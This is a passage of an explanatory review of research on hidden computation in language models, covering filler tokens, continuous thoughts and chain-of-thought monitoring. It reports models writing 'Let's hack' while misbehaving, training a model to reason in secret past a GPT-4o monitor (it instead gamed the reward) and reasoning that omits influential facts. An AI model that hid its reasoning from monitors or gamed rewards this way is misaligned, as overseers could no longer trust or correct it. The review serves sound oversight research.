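In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position normally gives about 16% of its attention to the question. With filler dots, this falls to 3% or 4%, while 10 dots receive 13% and 100 dots receive 18%. The dots themselves attend to the question and to one another. Much of the information the answer position would otherwise take directly from the question seems to reach it through the dots.

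The logit lens shows what some of that information is. In two-fact addition, the first number was easiest to read in layer 50, at the label just before the dots. It was the top-ranked number there in 79% of the questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. The second number was easiest to read in layer 51, at one of the dots (58%), and the sum was easiest to read in layer 59, at the answer position (88%). A J-lens gave the same layers and positions.

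DeepSeek V3 therefore seems to represent 74 and 6 in almost the same layers but mostly at different positions, and to combine them later. When it has extra positions, it spreads the work across them more than it packs the work into one vector. Some positions could still represent both numbers.

When the model got a sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable, but the correct sum was not. This suggests that the model often fails at the addition and not at the lookups. The same possibility made the GPT-3.5 experiment with two permutations hard to interpret. The readable numbers are better evidence for this than the missing sum, which is weak evidence by itself because a model about to give a wrong answer will rarely have the right one near the top of its last layers.

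In the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as at the answer position without filler. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore looks more like an ordinary pass spread over extra positions than a silent chain of thought, but Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on one task and a visual inspection.

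### Swapping and decoding the hidden values

To test whether the answer depends on the dots, Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They left the question unchanged but replaced the key-value cache at the dots with the cache from a similar question, such as one about gold plus carbon instead of tungsten plus carbon.

Across 405 pairs like this, the other question's answer rose from 88th place to 18th in the model's ranking of next tokens. The 12 positions where the lens could most often read the first number accounted for 93% of this rise. Transplanting the other 41 positions raised the answer only 12 places. Results were similar for the second number, with different positions selected.

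The model switched completely to the other answer in only 7% of cases for the first number and 3% for the second, compared with 13% for one-fact addition and 6% for the equations. It may have kept its original answer because it could still read the original question. The transplants are good evidence that the dots influence the answer, but they don't show where the model did the lookups. The layers at "tungsten" could have retrieved 74 before attention copied it to a dot.

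Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without using the correct answers. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the layers and subtracted each token's average score across questions, which removed tokens that appeared regardless of the question. They then added up the scores and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't see the question. For questions that the models answered correctly, Sonnet's top two guesses contained the hidden value, or both values in two-fact addition, 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task.

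When Sonnet received the list from a different question, its success rate fell to about 1%, so its answers didn't come from the type of task alone. But it did rely on context. In two-fact addition on DeepSeek V3, keeping only the numbers in the lists reduced Sonnet's success rate from 82% to 36%. When the lists kept the element names but the correct numbers were replaced with random ones, Sonnet still succeeded 39% of the time, presumably because it had learned the periodic table. The 82% therefore overstates how clearly the numbers stand out in DeepSeek V3's vectors.

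The equations are a cleaner test because made-up variable names give no hints. There, the value of the middle variable (79 in the example) was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases without help from Sonnet.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared thirteen models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven operations. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the filler counted from 1 to 100. These are the results for six of the models:

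| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, because it already scored at least 98.5% on both tasks without filler.

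The largest apparent gain, from 62% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. Opus 4.6 often ignored the instruction to answer immediately and wrote out its reasoning, in about 90% of replies in one setup. Baherwani and colleagues discarded these replies, which probably left mostly the easier problems. When they prevented Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning by writing the start of the answer themselves, its score with filler fell from 67% to about 57%. The API for Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this.

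Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers, and found that the kind mattered. This suggests that filler does more than provide blank positions. Nearly all kinds helped Claude Opus 4.5 to some extent, and counting helped most. In Qwen3-235B, counting didn't improve multiplication when the prompt included ten worked examples. The kinds that hurt multiplication most without worked examples tended to be the best ones when examples were included.

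Filler can also change how a model behaves. Filler made of animal names reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 91% to zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Smaller effects could have similar causes, so a change in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model used the filler to compute something.

### A hidden rule about the answer

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether filler helps a model do a second task. Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two four-digit numbers, but instructed it in the system prompt, which users normally don't see, to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. The model had to check this rule without writing anything before its answer.

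Without filler, Opus 4.5 correctly replied "N/A" to 33.5% of the problems with odd products. With filler, this rose to 44.5%, and its accuracy on the other problems was about the same as when it only had to multiply. If filler had just made it reply "N/A" more often to every kind of problem, that accuracy should have fallen. Filler made no significant difference with two harder rules, which involved remainders after division by 3 or 7.

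This is modest evidence of two computations in one pass. Opus 4.5 still missed more than half of the odd products, although it is very easy to check whether both numbers end in an odd digit, which is exactly when their product is odd. The model also never had to give two results, because "N/A" replaced the product.

With filler that it wrote itself, Qwen3-235B went from never replying "N/A" to doing so for 98.8% of odd products, but its accuracy on the other problems fell from 69% to 52%. It may have had to do less of the multiplication to check the rule, or it may have also replied "N/A" to some even products.

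### Can reasoning about one question help with another?

A model could also do hidden work while writing meaningful text, using its internal vectors to make progress on a second question while it writes about the first. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to do this, using pairs of maths word problems. The model wrote out its reasoning on both problems, but its reward depended on answering the second one correctly.

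In one version, the model lost reward if GPT-4o found anything relevant to the second question in its reasoning about the first. It learned to write almost nothing of substance about the first question and still got 96.5% of the second questions right. Deleting this text lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with one random token restored the original accuracy, so the model only needed some token in that place, not any hidden work carried by the text.

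In another version, the model lost more reward when it spent a larger share of its reasoning on the second question. This should have encouraged it to solve the second question while writing about the first. Instead, it wrote more reasoning about the first question, which reduced the share without any hidden work. Deleting the reasoning about the first question didn't affect its answers to the second, but deleting the reasoning about the second did.

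This training didn't teach the model to work on the second question in secret. The experiment doesn't rule out that it could have learned to, because the model had easier ways to earn the reward in both versions.

Training also did little to make filler useful. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication, but afterward it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, an insignificant difference. Training it to imitate filler written by Claude Opus 4.5 didn't help either. This is unsurprising, because the useful computation happens in Opus's internal vectors and isn't recorded in the filler text.

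Reinforcement learning raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right more than it raised the chance that a single attempt was right. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets a model explore several candidate answers within one pass. They point out that more varied answers would be enough to explain the result, and they have no direct evidence that the residual stream contained several candidates.

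### Gains without extra computation

Some of the benefit of filler does not come from working on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, so those positions had no access to the numbers the model had to multiply. Without worked examples in the prompt, counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% with the block. In another run, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with blocked filler.

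Filler could help in such cases by changing how the model distributes its attention. An attention head's weights across positions add up to one, so extra positions take weight from the others and change the head's output. Filler also increases the distance between the question and the answer. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, attribute similar gains to shifts in MLP activations, and they reproduced the gains by changing those activations directly.

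Internal measurements that seem to support extra computation can be ambiguous too. On a task that involved counting variables in code, filler made of animal names helped Qwen3-235B much more than filler made of Fibonacci numbers. Copying the vectors at the filler positions from a run with animal names into one with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference, but only in the first third of the layers. At the first layer, this does little more than replace one kind of filler with the other. A probe also predicted the correct answer more accurately from the animal names (70%, compared with 55% from the Fibonacci numbers), but this doesn't show that the model used the information.

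Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the problem raised accuracy by only 1.6. This is some evidence that the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem. But only filler after the problem separates it from the answer, so the added distance could also explain the difference.

Generic effects on attention are a less convincing explanation for the equation results, because DeepSeek V3's accuracy almost doubled and the dots contained values from the particular problem. But the transplants show only that the answer depends on the dots once they are present. The model might be passing results through the dots that it would otherwise have read directly, while the improvement comes from something else. Preventing DeepSeek V3's dots from attending to the question would test this. If accuracy fell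 from 61% back to about 31%, the improvement would have to depend on information the dots get from the question.

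## Do continuous thoughts explore several paths at once?

A continuous thought is a vector that a model receives as its next input in place of a token's embedding. Unlike a filler dot, it can carry a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, the training method from the first section, which uses the last layer's vector as the continuous thought. The model produces a fixed number of these thoughts before it resumes writing words.

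Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, computes probabilities for the next token as usual but doesn't pick one. The next input is an average of token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its embedding. In practice the software drops the least probable tokens first. Soft Thinking works with existing models and requires no training.

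Both methods take one pass per thought, so six thoughts need six passes before the answer. Like written reasoning, they add serial depth, so a correct answer after six thoughts doesn't show that any single pass did more than one thing. The relevant question is whether each thought, and the pass that processes it, carries several lines of reasoning at once. A vector could in principle hold several possible next steps, whereas a written token has to commit to one.

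Hao and colleagues concluded that Coconut's thoughts hold several paths at once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed to require search. In each puzzle, the model must decide which of two categories something belongs to, using rules such as "every dax is a wug", many of which don't lead to the answer. Coconut got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning.

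To see how Coconut searched, Hao and colleagues stopped its continuous thoughts early and made the model continue in words. In a puzzle about someone called Alex, the most probable category after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33, and other categories one step from Alex also had some probability. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch. They compare this to breadth-first search, which visits everything one step away, then everything two steps away. But the pass that produces the category name can also attend to the whole question, so the spread of probabilities could arise in that pass and doesn't show that the thought itself contained the alternatives.

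### A search through six nodes

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that continuous thoughts can carry out such a search. Their theorem is about directed graphs, which are nodes joined by one-way links. The prompt lists the links, a starting node and two possible destinations, and the model must identify the only one that is reachable from the start. For any fixed limits on the number of nodes and the input length, there is a two-layer transformer that solves this problem for every graph within the limits. It needs D continuous thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the most links needed to get from any node to another that it can reach.

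In the proof, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · (sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c),

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V_c| is the number of nodes in that set, and u_v is the embedding of node v. The embeddings have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular.

Take a graph with six nodes, A to F, and the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→D. The question is whether A can reach E or F. If each letter also stands for its node's embedding, the thoughts are:

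| Step | Nodes reached | Thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | A, B, C | (A + B + C)/√3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | (A + B + C + D + E)/√5 |

The dot product of the last thought with E is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and with F it is zero, so the answer is E.

Each pass through the two layers extends the search by one step. For each link, the first layer gathers both nodes at one token position, for example B and D for the link B→D. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose first node it already contains, which adds the second node of each of those links to the thought. An MLP then removes nodes with very small weights, which are noise, and makes the remaining weights equal.

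Written reasoning has to follow one branch at a time. If the model tries C first, it needs two steps, A→C and C→E. If it tries B first, it hits a dead end one step later and has to go back, so it needs four. For a graph with n nodes, the best known method for a transformer with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² written steps, while the theorem's D is always less than n. But Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning really needs that many, so the theorem doesn't prove that continuous thoughts have an advantage.

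The thoughts in this proof hold a set of nodes but don't record how the search reached each one, so the phrase "several paths" overstates what they contain. For example, the last thought doesn't show whether the search got from A to E through B or through C. The set is enough to decide which nodes are reachable, but comparing the lengths of two routes would require a separate running total for each. The search also applies the same operation to every node, as in the earlier example of updating eight probabilities with one matrix.

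The proof also requires a wide vector, because it gives every token in the vocabulary its own perpendicular direction. A narrower vector could hold as many nodes if the directions were only nearly perpendicular, but noise would build up. For example, a tree that branches three ways at each of six steps has 1,093 nodes. By the earlier √(k/d) estimate, holding them all in a vector of width 4096 would produce noise about half the size of the signal.

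Training can produce something like this search. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps, with each node represented by one token. The model solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts and about 75% with written reasoning. A 12-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%, and guessing would solve 50%.

The attention in the second layer largely matched the proof. At the first thought, links from nodes already reached got an average attention score of 2.12, and other links got 0.04. The search had narrowed by the fourth thought, when the average was 0.29 for all links from reached nodes but 2.23 for links on the correct path. The training data gave only one correct path per puzzle, so the model was not explicitly trained to keep the alternatives. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyses how training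 on the same kind of problem leads a model to keep them.

### Soft Thinking follows one token

Existing language models don't seem to search this way when they receive blended tokens. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested Soft Thinking on three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, using eight benchmarks of maths, science and code. Average accuracy was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than with ordinary written reasoning.

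To find out why, they ran nearly a million reasoning steps from one of the models, QwQ-32B, three times each. One run used the blend, one used only its most probable token, and one used only the second most probable. The blend's predictions for the next token were almost identical to those from the top token, and often had almost nothing in common with those from the second token.

This comparison exaggerates how much the model ignores, because most of the blends gave nearly all the weight to one token. The entropy of a blend's weights is zero when one token has all the weight. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average of 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B's blends, about the same as for two tokens with weights of 95.5% and 4.5%. Even a model that processed both tokens faithfully would make nearly the same predictions from such a blend as from the top token alone.

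A second test by Wu and colleagues avoids this problem. They picked steps where the top two tokens led to clearly different predictions, blended the tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and used the logit lens to compare the blend with each token alone. In the first two or three layers, the words associated with both tokens became more prominent. After that, the blend's readout converged on the heavier token's and overlapped less with the lighter token's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also settled on one of two blended countries, though later in the pass.

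The choice then reinforces itself, because the heavier token determines the prediction, which determines the next blend. As a result, the model ends up close to the text it would have written by always taking the most probable token. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the top tokens from each step with text generated that way.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (October 2026) report further supporting evidence in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on grade-school maths and sampled 512 answers to each question. With ordinary written reasoning, a single attempt was right 47.5% of the time, and at least one of the 512 was right for 89.5% of the questions. With Soft Thinking, where all 512 answers came from the same sequence of blends, the figures were 48.4% and 48.5%. If the blends had kept rival solutions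 available, some of the 512 answers should have followed them.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the collapse to pretraining. They gave Pythia-1B, an open model from 2023, equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens and measured the entropy of the logit lens readout. The entropy fell sharply in the last layers. It stayed high in a copy of the model with random weights, and saved versions of Pythia from different points in training showed the fall developing gradually. This fits with ordinary training, in which every pass ends with a prediction about one actual next token. But several candidates could still survive until the last layers, so the layer-by-layer comparison by Wu and colleagues is better evidence that the collapse happens early.

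Adding random noise to the blend's weights made Soft Thinking 0.4 to 1.1 points better than written reasoning on average. Wu and colleagues tried several noise levels before settling on one, which may account for part of this small gain. The noise sometimes gives a different token the largest weight, so the model's attempts vary more, but it doesn't make the model follow two tokens at once.

### How fine-tuned models avoid the search

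Coconut at least trains the model to use its thoughts, but on logic puzzles, the models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned, described in the first section, barely depend on them. These models had learned a shortcut. They found the answer while processing the question and only copied it from thought to thought. In a model that writes its reasoning, by contrast, the entity for the correct next step dominates the readouts at the early steps, and the final answer dominates only at the end.

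The original Coconut paper already contained a strong hint of this. Coconut's training begins with full written reasoning and replaces one more step with a thought at each stage, until only the answer is left in words. Hao and colleagues also ran the same stages without any thoughts, and with identical pause tokens in their place. These are GPT-2's scores on ProsQA:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
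| Answers only | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with no thoughts | 95.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from gradually removing the written steps. This kind of training rewards any method that reaches the right answer. GPT-2 has 12 layers and the puzzles take at most six steps, so the model could plausibly find the answer in a single pass, especially if it can work on many links in parallel, each at its own token position.

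Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found the same thing more widely. They tested GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut and with CODI, a method that trains a model's continuous thoughts to produce the same internal vectors just before the answer as written reasoning does. On ProsQA and a similar set of puzzles, the models usually gave their usual answer even when stopped before the first continuous thought. Models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps to do so, depending on the model and task.

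They also trained models that could answer immediately, after continuous thoughts, or after written reasoning, so that all three modes shared the same training. On the puzzles, Coconut then did no better than answering immediately, and CODI scored within 0.4 points of answering immediately. Coconut's advantage over models trained only on answers therefore probably comes from its training.

On maths problems, however, continuous thoughts do help, so their contents are worth examining. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-2 scored 34.1% with Coconut, compared with 21.6% when trained through the same stages without continuous thoughts and 24.1% with pause tokens instead. Written reasoning still scored higher, at 42.9%.

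### Width and training from scratch

Removing continuous thoughts lowers accuracy far more in models that learn with them from the beginning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers on a symbolic version of ProsQA. A two-layer model got 94.5% right with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Three more training runs at the same size averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without.

Both lower figures are well below the 50% that a model would get by guessing between the two destinations, so removing the thoughts must do more than stop the search. It probably puts the model in a situation that was absent from its training, where it often names a node that is neither destination. The drop shows that this model depends on its thoughts, but not how many paths they contain.

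In the readouts from the intermediate thoughts, the correct next node had the most probability, but the wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. The same was true of a model that first learned to write out its reasoning and then switched to continuous thoughts, so some training on written steps doesn't necessarily eliminate the alternatives.

This evidence still comes from decoding, and uncertainty about which node comes next would produce the same spread. In these experiments, the prompt also names the two destinations before the thoughts begin, so the model can favour nodes that seem to lead to one of them. A stronger test would name the destinations only after the last thought. If that thought held every reachable node, the model could use it to answer questions about any of them, as it could with the vector in the proof by Zhu and colleagues.

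Width turned out to matter more than depth. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made the models deeper while narrowing their vectors, so that each had about 15 million parameters:

| Layers | Width | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The narrow 12-layer model did about as well without continuous thoughts as with them. Below a certain width, extra layers didn't help either. At width 64, accuracy never exceeded 68.3%, even with 12 layers, and the thoughts added only a few points.

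A search that keeps many nodes in one vector should need width, and the proof gives a rough estimate of how much. Its construction stores node embeddings in three separate blocks, so it would need more than 120 dimensions for the 40 tokens in this vocabulary, though a trained model could pack the embeddings more tightly. Narrow models are also worse at many other things, so their poor accuracy doesn't by itself show that they lacked room for candidates.

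Depth alone doesn't cause the shortcut. A model trained from scratch with GPT-2's 12 layers and width of 768 still fell from 91.2% to 34.1% without its thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that something about pretraining or fine-tuning pushes GPT-2 toward the shortcut. The training targets also differed. The models trained from scratch had to name the first node after one thought, the second after two, and so on, which gives each thought a distinct role. Training GPT-2 with these targets would help separate the two explanations.

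### What the thoughts contain

Useful continuous thoughts often look like a compressed form of ordinary written reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten tokens closest to each thought and searched the lists for the steps of a correct solution to a maths problem. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. GPT-2 with Coconut had 10 and 3 in the list for one thought and 30 at the top of the list for the next. Two thoughts later, 5 and 8 appeared, then 40, and finally 70.

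The two products don't depend on each other, so the model could have computed both in the same pass. Here they appeared one after the other, as in a written solution. One example can't show that this is general, but the training does little to encourage computing steps in parallel, since each thought replaces part of a solution that goes through the steps in order.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete valid solution for 65% of all the problems that this model answered correctly, or 93% if they also allowed numbers taken directly from the question. For the other three models, the second figure was between 65% and 71%. Solutions from unrelated problems turned up in at most 8% of cases, so the length of the lists alone doesn't explain the matches.

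The researchers tested whether the decoded steps reflected the actual calculation by changing a number in the question and checking whether the decoded result changed to match. For GPT-2 with Coconut, every step of a solution passed at least two of three such checks in 84% of correctly answered problems. This is good evidence of one line of reasoning per problem, but the search looked for single solutions, so it would not have detected a second one computed at the same time.

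A model may not use its thoughts one step at a time even when the task requires steps in order. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used CODI to train a three-layer transformer to multiply a running number by each new input, add 1, and keep only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 6 and 9, the intermediate result is 4 × 6 + 1 = 25. The next step gives 25 × 9 + 1 = 226, so the answer is 26.

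The model had six thoughts for this problem, and the 25 could be decoded from all of them. To find where the model used the 25, Liang and Pan changed the second input and patched in vectors from the original run. In the layers where patching worked best, patching restored the right answer every time at the marker just before the thoughts, about 80% of the time at the first thought, about 70% at the second, and never at the later ones. So the model had done the important computation by the first two thoughts. The last input went directly from the prompt to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate result.

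On problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. The model may have managed without a full chain because multiplication can make earlier results less important. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no input could erase information this way, and the model did much worse. On 31-step problems, varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 didn't reliably produce a longer chain. These results show that extra thoughts can go largely unused, but they don't test parallel search because each task has only one path.

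Yes-or-no questions show competing answers more directly. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran Coconut and CODI models many times on questions from StrategyQA, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They kept the questions that got both "yes" and "no" answers. At each thought, they measured the probability of the less likely answer, which is at most 0.5.

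Li and colleagues' result depended on how they measured it. When they had the model score the two answers in its usual answer format, one dominated from early on. When they read each thought's vector in a separate, hand-written context, the weaker answer's support stayed considerable until it dropped at the last thought. They take this to mean that the output settles on one answer early while the vectors still contain information about the other.

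A vector with no information about the answer would also give "yes" and "no" about the same probability, so a high score on this measure can't show whether the vector encodes both answers as candidates or neither. Even if it encodes both, it might contain only a weight for each, with no separate reasoning to support either.

Li and colleagues also set single continuous thoughts to zero and traced the effects. The effects often skipped several thoughts and appeared in a later one, whereas changing a step in written reasoning mostly affected the next step. The skipping could mean that separate thoughts produced independent parts of a solution, which a later thought combined. It could also mean that the model computed the answer early and passed it directly to the end.

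### Training thoughts to hold several candidates

Ordinary training can lead to shortcuts, but researchers can counter this by giving each thought a target that contains several things. During training, *MUX* compares the words readable from each thought with a weighted blend, as described earlier, of the words in one part of a written solution, and penalises the difference. Each thought then has something specific to represent, so it is harder for the model to fill its thoughts with copies of the answer.

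On maths problems, *MUX* did better than every other continuous method it was compared with. With GPT-2, it also beat written reasoning on GSM8K, by 48.1% to 44.1%, but with Llama 3.1 8B, written reasoning did better, by 71.7% to 68.1%. In these problems, each blend contains the words of a single solution. The thoughts therefore compress one path, and the gains don't show that the model explores several.

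For search problems, the blend can instead give equal weight to every state the search has reached at a given step. *MUX* proves that a sequence of such thoughts can carry out a full breadth-first search, with one thought per step. In one of its two tests, the model must find the smallest non-negative total it can make by adding or subtracting each number in a list. For 3, 5 and 9, the answer is 9 − 5 − 3 = 1. After the first two numbers there are four possible totals (−8, −2, 2 and 8), and the second thought should hold all of them. In the other test, the model must decide whether five cards can make 24 through addition, subtraction and multiplication from left to right.

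| Method | Smallest total | Making 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Written reasoning | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| CoT2 (another continuous method) | 98.9% | 85.0% |
| *MUX* | 99.6% | 88.7% |

There were as many thoughts as steps in the search, so a model that followed one candidate per thought couldn't have examined them all. This is the best evidence so far that suitable training makes thoughts hold several candidates. Accuracy alone doesn't prove this, because the models that answered immediately were already right about 70% of the time, and some of the search may happen while the model reads the prompt. Removing or editing the thoughts would show how much of the search depends on them. For example, −8 in the second thought is the only route to the answer of 1, so one could delete it and check whether the model then gives the next smallest total,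 7.

It is also unclear how far this extends beyond small puzzles, where a program can build the targets by listing every state. Maths word problems have no such list, so one could instead train on several correct solutions to the same problem, but Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which Coconut and CODI did not benefit from the extra solutions.

Their own method learns a distribution over whole sequences of thoughts instead of fitting several paths into one vector. It draws a new sequence for each attempt, much as a model with written reasoning can write a different solution each time. With GPT-2 on MATH500, a set of competition problems far too hard for a model of this size, at least one of 512 attempts was right for 43.4% of the problems, compared with 38.0% for *MUX* and 43.5% for written reasoning. On single attempts, the new method was slightly worse than *MUX*, at 1.5% compared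 with 2.2%. With 512 attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses, but the comparison suggests that separate runs are currently an easier way to get a variety of solutions than holding them all in a single vector.

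## What does hidden parallel work mean for reading a chain of thought?

People can read reasoning in words, which is a large advantage over reasoning in continuous thoughts. A developer can also have another model, called a monitor, read every chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend this as an added layer of safety, though they expect it to miss some cases. Misbehaving models have sometimes written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which made the misbehaviour easy to catch.

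Monitoring a chain of thought depends on the relevant information appearing in the text, and hidden computation can leave it out in at least three ways. Suppose a company asks a model which of two applicants to hire, and the model writes a page comparing their experience. One applicant's name may have swayed the choice without appearing among the reasons. The model may have settled on an applicant before it wrote the first word. It may also have been working out something else while it wrote, such as whether the company is real or part of a test.

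Each of these failures can happen without the others, and each requires a different kind of experiment. To detect an omitted factor, researchers change the factor and check whether the answer changes while the stated reasons leave it out. To detect an early answer, they try to decode the answer from the model's vectors before the reasoning starts. To detect a parallel computation, they look for results that aren't needed to produce the visible text.

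Hidden reasoning and private word meanings also affect faithfulness and monitorability differently. If a model decides to cheat before writing "Let's hack", the text is a poor record of how it reached the decision, but it contains everything a monitor needs to catch the cheating. Conversely, if a model did all its reasoning in the text but used words in a private sense that nobody could decode, the text would be perfectly faithful but useless to a monitor. Korbak and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think models mostly use words as people do because the models learned from human text.

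*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three problems: the chain of thought lacks the relevant information, it contains the information in a form nobody can understand, or it is clear but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. A better monitor can fix only the last. Hidden computation mostly causes the first, which is the hardest to fix from outside the model.

### Reasons that never appear

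Many studies have found that models given a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question often use it without writing that they did. One explanation is that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without reasoning, so the text was only a justification written afterward.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether the problem disappears when a model needs its reasoning. In their main example, Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. To measure the influence of one fact, such as the patient's sex, they sampled 1,000 or more chains of thought with and without the sentence that stated it.

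If the model is right with probability p₁ when the record includes the fact and p₀ when it doesn't, then at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers with the fact depended on it. If deleting the patient's sex lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, for example, it influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

They kept only cases where the fact raised accuracy by more than eight percentage points and where the model, if it had to answer immediately, gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1%. In these cases, the model can't have known the diagnosis in advance and then justified it. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason, where merely repeating the fact didn't count as giving a reason. Age and sex also went largely unmentioned on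 a second medical task with 48 possible diseases.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry affected the diagnosis mostly by changing the written reasoning, perhaps by making some lines of thought slightly more likely at many tokens. A reader would see the changed reasoning but not that these facts had changed it. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had instead written a neutral analysis and adjusted the diagnosis in the last pass. They took chains of thought that the model had written without one of these facts, found the point where it had settled on an answer, added the fact to the record without letting it affect the earlier reasoning, and recomputed only the answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

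This is strong evidence that necessary reasoning can leave out an important influence, at least in models with up to 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks. The method can't identify which answers the fact influenced, though. It also has to assume that readers should expect the text to mention an effect of this size, because no chain of thought can list everything that affected it.

Developers could try to train models to write out more of the reasoning that matters. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that this improved both monitorability and faithfulness, but leaves open how well the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) advises against using its own scores as a training target, because a model might learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor. Under the method of Bürger and colleagues, for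 example, a model would get a perfect score if it named every fact in the record as a reason, even though readers couldn't tell which facts it had used.

### Answers readable before the reasoning

In *MicroLens* (November 2026), Zahedi, Zhu and Wu put 400 questions to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from 2025, and told it to think step by step. For the 258 questions it got right, they checked whether the answer was already the top word in a logit lens or J-lens readout at any layer and position before the reasoning began.

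| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable early (logit lens) | Readable early (J-lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% |
| Two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Several steps in a row | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% |

This test is lenient because it gives the answer hundreds of chances to reach the top. But a plausible wrong answer reached the top for at most 5% of questions in the first three groups, so chance explains little of the result. In the ordering puzzles, wrong answers reached the top more often than the right one. The model seems to have worked out those puzzles only as it wrote the last steps of its reasoning.

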